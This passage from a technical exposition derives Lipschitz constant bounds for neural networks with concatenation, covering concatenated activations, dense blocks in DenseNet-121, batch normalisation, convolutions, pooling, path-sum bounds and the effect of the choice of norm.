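- If $v > 0 > w$, the outputs are $(v, 0)$ and $(0, |w|)$. Their squared distance is $v^2 + w^2$, while the squared distance between the inputs is $(v + |w|)^2 = v^2 + w^2 + 2v|w|$, which is larger. The case $w > 0 > v$ is the same with the names exchanged.

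The distance between outputs never exceeds the distance between inputs, so the constant is 1. For example, with $v = 3$ and $w = -4$, the inputs are 7 apart and the outputs are 5 apart. The argument extends to vectors entry by entry and to every $p$-norm, since $(v^p + |w|^p)^{1/p} \le v + |w|$. The concatenation bound is $2^{1/p}$, which is twice the true constant when $p = 1$. In a chain of ten layers with this activation, using the $p = 2$ bound of $\sqrt{2}$ instead of 1 for each layer would multiply the overall bound by 32.

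The paper that introduced the concatenated ReLU has a similar result about Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a family of functions can fit random labels. When followed by a linear map, a concatenated ReLU has a complexity bound no larger than that of an ordinary ReLU, although it has twice as many outputs.

Biswas (2024), in *Hidden Synergy*, exploits the same fact across a whole residual network. Each block has the form

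$$z + W^+ \max(z, 0) + W^- \min(z, 0),$$

with the maximum and minimum taken entry by entry. For a single number with $W^+ = 2$ and $W^- = 3$, the addition rule gives $1 + 2 + 3 = 6$. But the slope is 3 where $z$ is positive and 4 where it is negative, so the true constant is 4. For matrices, Biswas takes the larger of $|W^+_{ij}|$ and $|W^-_{ij}|$ for each entry, instead of counting both. The result bounds the Lipschitz constant from the ∞-norm to the 1-norm, and is never larger than the sum of the absolute weight products over all routes through the network. It is also much cheaper to compute: the number of routes doubles with every layer, while the cost of the improved bound grows only linearly with depth.

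Smooth activations do not switch off completely, so a little of the overlap remains. This is why the constant of the concatenated LipSwish, $[\mathrm{LipSwish}(x); \mathrm{LipSwish}(-x)]$, is about 1.004 and not exactly 1. Here

$$\mathrm{LipSwish}(x) = \frac{x\,\sigma(\beta x)}{1.1}, \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}},$$

and the network learns the positive number $\beta$. For one input number the joint Jacobian has two entries, the slopes of the two halves, and its norm is the root of the sum of their squares. To find the maximum of this norm, write $g$ for the slope of $x\,\sigma(\beta x)$ at $x$. The slope of the same function at $-x$ is exactly $1 - g$, so the norm is

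$$\frac{\sqrt{g^2 + (1 - g)^2}}{1.1}.$$

The largest value of $g$ is about 1.0998. At that point, one half of the activation scales small input changes by a factor of almost 1 and the other by only 0.09, so the Lipschitz constant is $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.09^2} \approx 1.004$. Changing $\beta$ moves this point along the axis but does not change the maximum. For a vector input, each pair of outputs depends on just one entry, so $J^\top J$ is diagonal and the constant is still 1.004. Perugachi-Diaz and colleagues divide by 1.004 to make the activation 1-Lipschitz. Dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ instead would have given a constant of only 0.71 and shrunk signals more than necessary.

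A sine and a cosine trade off perfectly. *Generative Models as Distributions of Functions* uses a Fourier encoding, which turns coordinates into waves so that a network can represent fine detail:

$$\gamma(x) = [\cos(2\pi Bx);\, \sin(2\pi Bx)].$$

The sine and cosine halves each have the Lipschitz bound $2\pi\|B\|_2$, and the paper combines them into $\sqrt{8}\,\pi\|B\|_2$. Since $\sin^2 + \cos^2 = 1$, the joint Jacobian satisfies $J^\top J = 4\pi^2 B^\top B$, so the constant is exactly $2\pi\|B\|_2$ and the published bound is too large by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. This hardly affects the paper's argument that the constant is too large for stable training, because $\|B\|_2$ was in the hundreds.

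### Separate and overlapping inputs

So far every part has received the whole input. Suppose instead that $f$ reads only $x$ and $g$ reads only $y$, and that the joined function is $(f(x), g(y))$. If the two inputs change by $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$, the $p$-th power of the output change is at most

$$K_1^p \|\Delta x\|_p^p + K_2^p \|\Delta y\|_p^p \le \max(K_1, K_2)^p \left(\|\Delta x\|_p^p + \|\Delta y\|_p^p\right).$$

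The last bracket is the $p$-th power of the length of the whole input change, so $\max(K_1, K_2)$ is a Lipschitz bound. If $K_1$ and $K_2$ are exact, this maximum is the Lipschitz constant, because the entire change can be in the part of the input with the larger constant.

An ordinary activation function is a concatenation of this kind. A ReLU layer on 3,072 entries consists of 3,072 functions, each acting on a different entry. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, whereas the bound given by the root of the summed squares is about 55. Similarly, the constant of batch normalisation at test time is the largest factor by which it multiplies any channel.

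*Generative Models as Distributions of Functions* derives its looser lemma for separate inputs by replacing both $\|\Delta x\|_2^2$ and $\|\Delta y\|_2^2$ with their sum, which counts the whole input change twice. The paper applies the lemma to a network that receives pixel positions and colours, each with its own Fourier encoding. If both encodings have the same constant, the double counting makes the bound $\sqrt{2}$ times too large. The bound on each encoding is also $\sqrt{2}$ times too large, so the bound for this step is twice as large as it needs to be.

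Between these extremes, parts may share some coordinates but not others. Tsuzuku and colleagues prove that if every part has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$ in the 2-norm, and no coordinate is an input to more than $n$ parts, the joined function has the bound

$$\sqrt{n}\,L.$$

With separate inputs $n$ is 1, and with fully shared inputs it is the number of parts. One can also allow different constants and any finite $p$. Add up the $p$-th powers of the parts' bounds as before, but count each coordinate's change only for the parts that read it. This gives

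$$\Big(\max_j \sum_{i \,:\, f_i \text{ reads } x_j} K_i^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

For example, suppose three parts read the coordinates $(x_1, x_2)$, $(x_2, x_3)$ and $(x_3, x_4)$, and their constants are 3, 4 and 3, respectively. For $p = 2$, adding the squared constants of the parts that read each coordinate gives totals of 9, 25, 25 and 9, so the bound is $\sqrt{25} = 5$. Tsuzuku and colleagues' formula gives $\sqrt{2} \cdot 4 \approx 5.66$, and the concatenation bound gives $\sqrt{34} \approx 5.83$.

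In image networks, $n$ is the largest number of windows that contain the same pixel. Tsuzuku and colleagues count it from the window size and the stride, which is the number of pixels the window moves at each step. For a window of height $h_k$ and width $w_k$ with strides $h_s$ and $w_s$, on an image of height $h$ and width $w$ after padding, the count is

$$n = \left\lceil \frac{\min(h_k,\, h - h_k + 1)}{h_s} \right\rceil \cdot \left\lceil \frac{\min(w_k,\, w - w_k + 1)}{w_s} \right\rceil.$$

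Earlier work by Cisse and colleagues used the area of the window instead of $n$. For the 4×4 convolutions with stride 2 in one of Tsuzuku and colleagues' test networks, the area is 16 and $n$ is 4, so using $n$ halves the layer's bound. Max-pooling, which outputs the largest value in each window, has constant 1 when the windows do not overlap. For 3×3 windows with stride 2, the formula gives $n = 4$ and a bound of 2. This bound is exact because one bright pixel can be the maximum of four windows at once.

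### Choosing a calculation

Start by checking which coordinates each part reads, since the formula above needs no information about the parts beyond their constants.

If the parts are linear, the true constant is the norm of the stacked matrix. This is the largest absolute column sum for $p = 1$ and the largest absolute row sum for $p = \infty$. For $p = 2$, it can be computed by applying the power method to the stack. Each step multiplies a vector by $A$ and by $B$, multiplies the results by $A^\top$ and $B^\top$, and adds them. This takes about as much computation as one step on $A$ plus one step on $B$. As Luo and colleagues note, the error after $T$ steps is proportional to $(\sigma_2/\sigma_1)^T$, where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the two largest singular values, so the method is slow when these are close.

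Because the power method approaches the norm from below, Tsuzuku and colleagues give a margin to add. Let $R_k$ be the estimate of the squared norm after $k$ steps, $d$ the number of inputs, and $\Delta_k = d\,(R_k - R_{k-1})$. The true squared norm exceeds $R_k$ by less than

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta_k + \sqrt{\Delta_k (4R_k + \Delta_k)}\right)$$

with a probability of at least about 20% for one random starting vector. That sounds useless, but with 128 starting vectors and the largest of the resulting upper bounds, the probability of failure is below $10^{-12}$.

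Many parts begin with a linear map and continue with something more complicated, $f_i(x) = g_i(W_i x)$, where only a Lipschitz bound $K_i$ for $g_i$ is available. Then one can still treat the linear maps jointly. For $p = 2$ the result is

$$\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}\big(K_1^2\, W_1^\top W_1 + \dots + K_k^2\, W_k^\top W_k\big)},$$

which, by Weyl's inequality, is never larger than the concatenation bound with the constants $K_i \|W_i\|_2$. If $W_1 = \mathrm{diag}(1,0)$, $W_2 = \mathrm{diag}(0,1)$, $K_1 = 3$ and $K_2 = 4$, it gives 4 instead of 5.

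Tightening the bound further soon takes a lot of computation, because the NP-hardness that Froese and colleagues proved already applies to a single two-layer part. For small parts, one can use methods designed for whole networks, because two networks of equal depth that share an input form one wider network. Luo and colleagues describe two such methods. LipSDP finds an upper bound for the 2-norm by semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices. LipMIP uses mixed-integer programming to find the exact constant of a ReLU network for the 1-norm or the ∞-norm on a bounded set of inputs. Both take far more computation than multiplying layer norms. CLEVER, which samples gradients and extrapolates to the largest, takes less, but its estimate may be too low and so cannot serve as a certificate.

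For large nonlinear parts, we usually have to work with a single Lipschitz bound per part. It is then often better to improve these bounds than the way they are combined. With exact constants for two parts, combining them in the 2-norm overestimates the true constant by at most 41%, but the product of layer norms inside a part may be a much larger overestimate. SeqLip, a method from *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that accounts for the alignment of consecutive layers, sometimes gave a bound up to 8 times smaller than that product. In a dense layer $[x; f(x)]$, only a better bound on $f$ can improve the result, because the concatenation step adds no error.

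## How the bound grows through a dense block

Let $x_0$ be the input of a dense block, and let $x_i$ be the group of features that layer $i$ adds:

$$x_i = f_i([x_0;\, x_1;\, \dots;\, x_{i-1}]).$$

After $n$ layers the output is $[x_0; x_1; \dots; x_n]$. Suppose each $f_i$ has a Lipschitz bound $L_i$ in the $p$-norm. Each group $x_i$ is a function of $x_0$, so it has a Lipschitz bound $c_i$ with respect to $x_0$, and we can compute these bounds in order.

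### One constant per group

The first constant is $c_0 = 1$, because $x_0$ is the input itself. When layer $i$ computes its features, the groups $x_0, \dots, x_{i-1}$ are parts that share the input $x_0$. The concatenation bound combines their constants, and the composition rule multiplies the result by $L_i$:

$$c_i = L_i \left(c_0^p + c_1^p + \dots + c_{i-1}^p\right)^{1/p},$$

or $c_i = L_i \max(c_0, \dots, c_{i-1})$ for $p = \infty$. Applying the concatenation bound once more, to all the groups, gives the bound for the whole block:

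$$C_n = \left(c_0^p + c_1^p + \dots + c_n^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

For a block of two layers with $L_1 = 1$, $L_2 = 0.5$ and $p = 2$, we have $c_0 = 1$ and $c_1 = 1$. The second layer receives a joined vector with the bound $\sqrt{2}$, so $c_2 = 0.5\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$. The block's bound is $\sqrt{1 + 1 + 0.5} = \sqrt{2.5} \approx 1.58$.

There is also a closed formula. Let $C_i$ be the bound for the vector that exists after layer $i$, so that $C_0 = 1$ and $c_i = L_i C_{i-1}$. For finite $p$,

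$$C_i^p = C_{i-1}^p + c_i^p = C_{i-1}^p + L_i^p C_{i-1}^p = (1 + L_i^p)\, C_{i-1}^p.$$

Each layer therefore multiplies the bound by $(1 + L_i^p)^{1/p}$, and

$$C_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 + L_i^p)^{1/p}.$$

For $p = \infty$ the factors are $\max(1, L_i)$. In the example, the product is $\sqrt{2} \cdot \sqrt{1.25} = \sqrt{2.5}$, as before.

Perugachi-Diaz and colleagues treat the block as a chain of layers $[x; f(x)]$, bound each layer's Lipschitz constant by $\sqrt{2}$ when $f$ is 1-Lipschitz and $p = 2$, and multiply these bounds. The recursion gives the same product but also a separate constant for each group, which is useful when later operations treat the groups differently.

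If every $L_i$ is 1, the block's bound is $2^{n/p}$, or 1 for $p = \infty$. For $p = 2$ the constants of the groups are 1, 1, 1.41, 2, 2.83 and so on.

Some blocks attain this bound. Let $x_0$ be a number $t$ and let every layer output the sum of its inputs, which is 1-Lipschitz in the 1-norm. The groups are $t, t, 2t, 4t, \dots$, and after $n$ layers their absolute values add up to $2^n |t|$, which equals the bound. For $p = 2$, let each layer output a weighted sum whose weights form a unit vector in the direction of the layer's input at $t = 1$. Each layer then multiplies the length of the concatenated output by $\sqrt{2}$. A tighter bound for all blocks therefore needs more information about the layers than the constants $L_i$.

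### The 58 dense layers of DenseNet-121

The four blocks of DenseNet-121 have 58 dense layers in all. Suppose that each new-feature function is 1-Lipschitz in the norm used, and ignore everything outside the blocks. The bound is then

- $2^{58} \approx 2.9 \times 10^{17}$ for $p = 1$;
- $2^{29} \approx 5.4 \times 10^8$ for $p = 2$;
- 1 for $p = \infty$.

For $p = 2$, the four blocks contribute factors of 8, 64, 4,096 and 256. These bounds assume that each function in a block has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The functions in a trained DenseNet may have much larger constants, and the true constant of the whole network may be far below the product of the bounds. The assumption also restricts the weights differently in each norm, so the small bound for $p = \infty$ may require tighter limits on them.

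The outcome depends strongly on $L$, the constant that all 58 functions are supposed to have:

| $L$ | $p = 1$ | $p = 2$ | $p = \infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 252 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 0.5 | $1.6 \times 10^{10}$ | 646 | 1 |
| 1 | $2.9 \times 10^{17}$ | $5.4 \times 10^8$ | 1 |
| 2 | $4.7 \times 10^{27}$ | $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ | $2.9 \times 10^{17}$ |

When $L$ is small, the bound grows much more slowly for $p = 2$ than for $p = 1$, because the factor $\sqrt{1 + L^2}$ contains the square of $L$. For $p = \infty$, the new features don't increase the bound as long as $L$ is at most 1, because the identity already has a Lipschitz constant of 1. If $L$ is greater than 1, the bound grows exponentially for $p = \infty$ too.

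A chain of 58 residual layers $x + f(x)$ with the same constants would have the bound $(1 + L)^{58}$ in every norm. This equals the dense network's bound for $p = 1$ and exceeds it for every larger $p$.

### Batch normalisation

To use these formulas on a real network, we need the $L_i$. In DenseNet-121, each $f_i$ contains a 1×1 convolution and then a 3×3 convolution, each preceded by batch normalisation and a ReLU. The ReLUs have Lipschitz constant 1, so we only need to bound the constants of the convolutions and normalisations.

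At test time, batch normalisation multiplies each channel by a fixed factor $\gamma / \sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the channel's variance recorded in training, $\gamma$ is a learned scale and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. With $\gamma = 1$, a channel with variance 0.01 is multiplied by about 10. Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, say that estimates for whole networks rarely include this factor.

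The first normalisation in $f_i$ acts on the joined features. Since it scales each channel separately, it turns a group with constant $c_j$ into one with a constant of at most $s_{ij} c_j$, where $s_{ij}$ is the largest absolute factor that layer $i$ applies to any channel of group $j$. Let $M_i$ be a Lipschitz bound for the remaining operations in $f_i$. The recursion becomes

$$c_i = M_i \left((s_{i0}\, c_0)^p + \dots + (s_{i,i-1}\, c_{i-1})^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

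The product formula would multiply every group's constant by the largest normalisation factor $s_{ij}$. Suppose that $p = 2$ and two groups have constants 1 and 0.1 and scale factors 2 and 10. Using the largest factor for both groups gives $10\sqrt{1 + 0.01} \approx 10.05$, while using each group's own factor gives $\sqrt{2^2 + 1^2} \approx 2.24$. It is plausible for a group with a small constant to have a large scale factor, because a group that reacts weakly to the input tends to vary little, and batch normalisation amplifies channels that vary little.

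The normalisation is inside $f_i$, so it does not affect the copy of the features that the dense layer passes on. Each later layer normalises that copy with its own learned scales.

Treating neighbouring operations jointly can reduce the bound further. Tsuzuku and colleagues note that a convolution followed by batch normalisation is one linear map at test time, and they compute its norm directly. In $f_i$ this applies to the 1×1 convolution and the second normalisation. The first normalisation can also be included, despite the ReLU in between, because a ReLU either keeps or blocks each channel's change at a given pixel, and the scaling can happen before or after that with the same result. If $S$ and $S'$ are the diagonal matrices of the two normalisations and $W$ is the matrix of the 1×1 convolution, the operations up to and including the second normalisation have a Lipschitz constant of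 at most $\|S' W S\|_p$. This is never larger than $\|S'\|_p \|W\|_p \|S\|_p$. For instance, with $S = \mathrm{diag}(1, 10)$, $W = (1 \;\; 0.1)$ and no second normalisation, the separate norms multiply to 10.05 for $p = 2$, but $WS = (1 \;\; 1)$ has norm 1.41.

During training, Tsuzuku and colleagues run only one step of the power method per update and keep the resulting vector for the next update. On a batch normalisation layer by itself, this vector converges to a single channel and stays there, even if another channel later gets a larger factor. They therefore add a small perturbation to the vector at every step.

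### Convolutions

A 1×1 convolution applies the same matrix at every pixel, and its patches don't overlap, so for $p = 2$ its norm is exactly the spectral norm of that matrix, which is easy to compute. In DenseNet-121, the largest such matrix inside a dense layer is 128 × 992.

For the 3×3 convolutions, Delattre and colleagues propose Gram iteration, which, unlike the power method, approaches the spectral norm from above. It repeatedly replaces a matrix $G$ by $G^* G$, where $G^*$ is the conjugate transpose. Each step squares the singular values, so the largest soon dominates the rest. After $m$ steps, the method takes the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared absolute entries) and then the $2^m$-th root of that norm. On random 2,000 × 1,000 matrices, Gram iteration converged in fewer than 15 steps, while the power method needed more than 2,000.

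For a convolution, a Fourier transform first splits the large matrix into one small matrix per frequency, and the largest of their norms is the norm of the convolution. This is exact only for circular padding, where a filter that reaches over one edge of the image continues at the opposite edge. DenseNets pad the image with zeros instead. The difference is usually small, but the circular value can be lower than the true norm, in which case it is not an upper bound. For one convolution in a trained ResNet-18, Gram iteration gave 4.39, while the power method on the zero-padded convolution had already reached 4.41.

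Small errors in the layer bounds matter because they multiply across layers. Delattre and colleagues bounded the whole ResNet-18 with several methods and compared the results with a reference from 100 steps of the power method per layer. Gram iteration gave a bound 1.47 times the reference. Two earlier methods, which overestimated many layers by more, gave bounds 88 and $3 \times 10^{10}$ times the reference.

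A dense layer dampens the effect of overestimating $L_i$, because the identity contributes an exact 1. Suppose every $L_i$ is 0.5 and we overestimate it by 10%. For $p = 2$, each factor rises from $\sqrt{1.25}$ to $\sqrt{1.3025}$, about 2%. Over 58 dense layers, the bound becomes 3.3 times too large. In a plain chain of 58 layers, the same relative error would make it 252 times too large.

### Pooling and transitions

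Pooling acts on each channel separately, so it multiplies every group's constant by the same number. Averaging over non-overlapping windows of $m$ pixels has constant $m^{-1/p}$. For the 2×2 windows in a transition layer, the constant is 1/4 for $p = 1$, 1/2 for $p = 2$ and 1 for $p = \infty$.

Before its first block, DenseNet-121 also has a max-pooling layer with 3×3 windows and stride 2. The Lipschitz constant of such a layer in the $p$-norm is $4^{1/p}$, which is 4 for $p = 1$, 2 for $p = 2$, and 1 for $p = \infty$. Gouk and colleagues give 1 for max-pooling in every $p$-norm, but for finite $p$ this holds only if the windows do not overlap.

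After the last block, the network averages each 7×7 map to a single number, an operation with Lipschitz constant $49^{-1/p}$. Multiplying the constants of all the pooling layers gives $4 \cdot (1/4)^3 / 49 = 1/784$ for $p = 1$ and $2 \cdot (1/2)^3 / 7 = 1/28$ for $p = 2$. If the new-feature functions are 1-Lipschitz, this factor lowers the bound for $p = 2$ from 540 million to 19 million. Each additional dense layer multiplies the bound again but leaves the pooling factor unchanged.

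The transition's 1×1 convolution mixes all the groups, so they no longer have separate constants after it. The next block starts with one group. One can either set its $c_0$ to the constant accumulated so far, or set it to 1 and multiply the blocks' bounds at the end. Both give the same result.

Such rules are easy to get wrong. In their appendix, Delattre and colleagues omit a square root from the max-pooling rule of Tsuzuku and colleagues. The resulting bound is still valid, but for the layer above it is 4 instead of 2. Their rule for residual layers contains a more serious error. It bounds the constant after a layer by $K + K_f$, where $K$ is the constant before the layer and $K_f$ is that of the residual function. The correct expression is $K + K_f K$, because the residual function receives an input that earlier layers have stretched. For example, two layers that each compute $x + x$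 multiply the input by 4, but the printed rule gives 3.

### The path-sum bound

So far, the first matrix in each layer has entered the calculation through a single norm. One can instead split the matrix by source. If a layer applies $W$ to two joined groups $x$ and $y$, some columns of $W$ multiply $x$ and the others multiply $y$:

$$W \begin{bmatrix} x \\ y \end{bmatrix} = W_1 x + W_2 y.$$

The input is joined, but the output is a sum, so the composition and addition rules are enough. If $x$ and $y$ have constants $c_x$ and $c_y$, the result has the bound

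$$\|W_1\|_p\, c_x + \|W_2\|_p\, c_y.$$

Normalisation and ReLU can come before $W$, as in a DenseNet, because they act on each channel separately and so do not mix the groups. The scale factors then multiply $c_x$ and $c_y$ as before.

For a whole block, let $W_{ij}$ be the columns of layer $i$'s first matrix that multiply group $j$, and let $a_{ij}$ be $\|W_{ij}\|_p$ times the constants of the other operations on that route through layer $i$. Then

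$$c_i = a_{i0}\, c_0 + a_{i1}\, c_1 + \dots + a_{i,i-1}\, c_{i-1}.$$

Substituting the earlier constants gives $c_1 = a_{10}$ and $c_2 = a_{20} + a_{21} a_{10}$ for the first two layers. The name reflects the two routes from $x_0$ to $x_2$, one direct and one through $x_1$, each of which contributes the product of the constants along it. The number of routes to a group doubles with every layer. The last group in DenseNet-121's third block has $2^{23}$ routes, about 8.4 million, but the recursion needs only 300 products for the entire block.

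Luo and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind for any network without loops. Each node $v$ applies a function $h_v$ to each of its inputs and adds the results. The Lipschitz constant of the network is at most the sum, over all routes from input to output, of the product of the Lipschitz constants of the $h_v$ along the route. They prove this by applying the triangle inequality at each node in order.

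The theorem covers nodes that add their inputs, but a dense layer concatenates them, so the layer must first be rewritten as a sum. $W_1$ and $W_2$ each become a node, and both feed an identity node that adds their outputs. Later nodes apply the bias, the activation and everything else that follows. Keeping $W$ as a single node and giving both routes the constant $\|W\|_p$ would yield $\|W\|_p (c_x + c_y)$, which is a valid bound but never better than the concatenation bound, $\|W\|_p (c_x^p + c_y^p)^{1/p}$.

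Luo and colleagues present their theorem as new and describe earlier work, including the 2018 paper *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, as limited to sequential networks. That paper's SeqLip algorithm does have this limit, but its AutoLip algorithm works for any function that a program can differentiate automatically. AutoLip goes through the operations in order. For each one, it multiplies the largest norm of the partial derivative with respect to each input by that input's constant, then adds the products. The partial derivatives of $W[x; y]$ with respect to $x$ and $y$ are $W_1$ and $W_2$, so AutoLip produces the path-sum bound for concatenated inputs directly.

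A transition layer is a bottleneck that every route must pass through. Luo and colleagues recommend bounding the pieces between such points separately and multiplying the results, and they expect a tighter bound than the path sum over the whole network gives. Multiplying the path sums of the pieces gives the same number, because the sum over complete routes factors into the sum over routes before the bottleneck and the sum over routes after it. Splitting the network helps because one can then use a better bound for some of the pieces, such as the concatenation bound for a dense block.

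### Which bound is smaller

For two groups and $p = 2$, the two candidates are

$$\text{path-sum: } \|W_1\|_2\, c_x + \|W_2\|_2\, c_y, \qquad \text{concatenation: } \|W\|_2 \sqrt{c_x^2 + c_y^2}.$$

Let $W = [I, I]/\sqrt{2}$, which adds the two groups and divides by $\sqrt{2}$, and let the groups' Lipschitz constants be 1 and 0.1. The norm of $W$ is 1, and each half has norm $1/\sqrt{2}$. The path-sum bound is $1.1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.78$, and the concatenation bound is $\sqrt{1.01} \approx 1.005$. The concatenation bound is larger because it uses the full norm of $W$, which is reached only when the two groups change equally, and here the second group can hardly change.

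Now let $W$ be the identity on both groups, with both Lipschitz constants equal to 1. Both halves have norm 1, so the path-sum bound is 2, while the concatenation bound is $\sqrt{2}$. This time the loss comes from the triangle inequality, which allows for the case where $W_1 x$ and $W_2 y$ point in the same direction, even though they occupy separate coordinates.

With $k$ groups, the path-sum bound is at most $\sqrt{k}$ times the concatenation bound, because no $W_j$ has a larger norm than $W$ and the sum of $k$ constants is at most $\sqrt{k}$ times the square root of the sum of their squares. The concatenation bound, however, can be larger than the path-sum bound by any factor. If a layer's weights are nearly zero for the one group that reacts strongly to the input, the path-sum bound can be close to zero while the concatenation bound is not.

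For $p = 1$, the path-sum bound is never larger than the concatenation bound. The norm of $W$ is then its largest absolute column sum, which is the larger of $\|W_1\|_1$ and $\|W_2\|_1$, and the concatenation bound applies this norm to both groups. For every other $p$, including $\infty$, either bound can be smaller.

The two bounds can differ greatly over a whole block. Suppose that all groups have the same width and layer $i$ adds the $i$ groups it receives and divides the sum by $\sqrt{i}$. Its matrix has spectral norm 1, so for $p = 2$ the concatenation bound gives the 24th new group a constant of $2^{11.5} \approx 2{,}896$. The path-sum bound gives 194, which is the true value because no terms cancel. If each layer instead copies everything it receives, the concatenation bound of 2,896 is exact, and the path-sum bound is $2^{23}$, about 8.4 million.

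Both rules give valid upper bounds, so one can use the smaller at each layer. Because a smaller $c_i$ never increases a later constant, the final bound is no larger than the one from using either rule throughout.

A weighted version of the concatenation bound does at least as well as both rules for any single layer. Multiply each group $j$ by a positive number $d_j$ before joining, and divide the corresponding columns of $W$ by $d_j$ to compensate. The function stays the same, but its bound for $p = 2$ is now

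$$\big\|[W_1/d_1,\, \dots,\, W_k/d_k]\big\|_2 \, \sqrt{(d_1 c_1)^2 + \dots + (d_k c_k)^2}.$$

Here $c_1, \dots, c_k$ are the constants of the $k$ groups that the layer receives. Setting every $d_j = 1$ gives the ordinary concatenation bound. If the $W_j$ and $c_j$ are nonzero, setting $d_j^2 = \|W_j\|_2 / c_j$ makes the expression at most the path-sum bound. This holds because the norm of the divided matrix is at most the square root of the sum of its blocks' squared norms, so both factors are at most $\sqrt{\sum_j \|W_j\|_2\, c_j}$.

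Other choices of the $d_i$ can give a smaller bound than either of these. Take three groups with constants 1, 0.1 and 1, and let $W$ output $(x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and, in separate coordinates, $x_3$. The path-sum bound is 1.78 and the concatenation bound is 1.42. With $d_1^2 = 0.55$, $d_2^2 = 5.5$ and $d_3 = 1$, the divided matrix still has norm 1, and the bound is $\sqrt{0.55 + 0.055 + 1} \approx 1.27$.

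## What the choice of p changes

For $p = \infty$, concatenation does not increase the Lipschitz bound. If every part is 1-Lipschitz, so is the joined function, however many parts there are. This advantage may not last through the whole calculation, because a network usually multiplies the joined vector by a matrix next, and that multiplication can increase the bound most in the ∞-norm.

### The cost moves to the next matrix

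Suppose that $k$ parts each have constant 1 and that the next layer applies a matrix $W = [W_1, \dots, W_k]$ to their joined outputs. Each block $W_i$ multiplies the output of part $i$ and has operator norm 1 in the $p$-norm. If the output of part $i$ changes by $a_i$, then

$$\Big\|\sum_i W_i a_i\Big\|_p \le \sum_i \|a_i\|_p \le k^{1/q} \Big(\sum_i \|a_i\|_p^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The second step applies Hölder's inequality to the $k$ numbers $\|a_i\|_p$ and a list of $k$ ones. The last factor is the $p$-norm of the joined change, so $\|W\|_p$ is at most $k^{1/q}$. It reaches this value when every block is the identity, because if the changes $a_i$ are equal, the norm of their sum is then the sum of their norms.

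| Norm | Joining $k$ unit parts | Next matrix, at worst | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 1$ | $k$ | 1 | $k$ |
| $p = 2$ | $\sqrt{k}$ | $\sqrt{k}$ | $k$ |
| $p = \infty$ | 1 | $k$ | $k$ |

The product is $k^{1/p + 1/q} = k$ for every $p$. The addition rule gives the same number directly, since the two steps together add $k$ functions, each with constant 1.

A particular matrix may have a norm below $k^{1/q}$, and then the product can depend on $p$. If $W$ acts on only one of the $k$ groups, its norm is 1 for every $p$, so the ∞-norm gives the best bound, with a product of 1, compared with $\sqrt{k}$ for $p = 2$ and $k$ for $p = 1$.

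Pooling gives an example in which the order is reversed. Pintore and Després (2024), in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, rewrite the maximum of two numbers as

$$\max(a, b) = \tfrac{1}{2}(a + b) + \tfrac{1}{2}|a - b|,$$

so that they can treat max-pooling like a linear layer. The sum and the difference each have constant $2^{1/q}$, again by Hölder's inequality, and the addition rule therefore gives $2^{1/q}$ for the maximum. The true constant is 1 in every $p$-norm, so this route loses nothing for $p = 1$ and a factor of 2 for $p = \infty$. Repeating it for a window of four pixels gives 1 for $p = 1$, 2.83 for $p = 2$ and 8 for $p = \infty$.

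### Rotations

The table above assumes that the blocks have norm 1 in whichever norm is in use, but a matrix with norm 1 in one norm may have a larger one in another. Take the rotation

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ -0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

It leaves every straight-line length unchanged, so its spectral norm is 1. Its absolute row sums and column sums are all 1.4. The vector $(1, 1)$, for instance, goes to $(1.4, -0.2)$, which is 1.4 times as long in the ∞-norm. The formula for a dense layer then gives the exact constants of $[x; Wx]$:

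| Norm | $\lVert W \rVert_p$ | Constant of $[x; Wx]$ |
|---|---|---|
| $p = 1$ | 1.4 | $1 + 1.4 = 2.4$ |
| $p = 2$ | 1 | $\sqrt{1 + 1} \approx 1.414$ |
| $p = \infty$ | 1.4 | $\max(1, 1.4) = 1.4$ |

The advantage of the ∞-norm over the 2-norm has almost vanished. For a rotation by 45° it vanishes completely, as both constants are $\sqrt{2}$.

In higher dimensions, the ∞-norm can give a much larger Lipschitz constant than the 2-norm. A row with $n$ entries has a 1-norm of at most $\sqrt{n}$ times its 2-norm, so $\|W\|_\infty \le \sqrt{n}\,\|W\|_2$ for a matrix with $n$ columns. Whenever $n$ is a power of 2, some orthogonal $n \times n$ matrix with entries $\pm 1/\sqrt{n}$ reaches this bound, since its spectral norm is 1 and its absolute row sums are $\sqrt{n}$. With such a $W$ and $n = 64$, the dense layer $[x; Wx]$ has constant 8 for $p = \infty$ but still $\sqrt{2}$ for $p = 2$.

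Random matrices are less extreme but show the same tendency. If a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix has independent normal entries with mean 0 and variance 1, its spectral norm is about 64, while a typical absolute row sum is about 817. The spectral norm can also be the larger of the two. For example, a matrix that copies one number into $n$ outputs has row-sum norm 1 and spectral norm $\sqrt{n}$.

Keeping the bound of 1 for the dense layers of DenseNet-121 in the ∞-norm may require much smaller weights in a layer that mixes many channels.

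### The input norm and the hidden norms

The norm on the input determines which perturbations a guarantee covers, so it has to match the threat one cares about. Nothing outside the calculation depends on the norms of the hidden layers. If $f$ has constant $K_{s \to r}$ from the $s$-norm to the $r$-norm, and $g$ has constant $K_{r \to t}$, then

$$\|g(f(x)) - g(f(y))\|_t \le K_{r \to t}\, K_{s \to r}\, \|x - y\|_s.$$

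The intermediate norm $r$ affects only the two layers' Lipschitz constants, not the composed function, so every choice of $r$ gives a valid bound and one can keep the smallest. For example, if the first layer copies a number into 64 features and the second reads only one of them, using the 2-norm between the layers gives a bound of $8 \cdot 1 = 8$, while the ∞-norm gives 1, the true Lipschitz constant.

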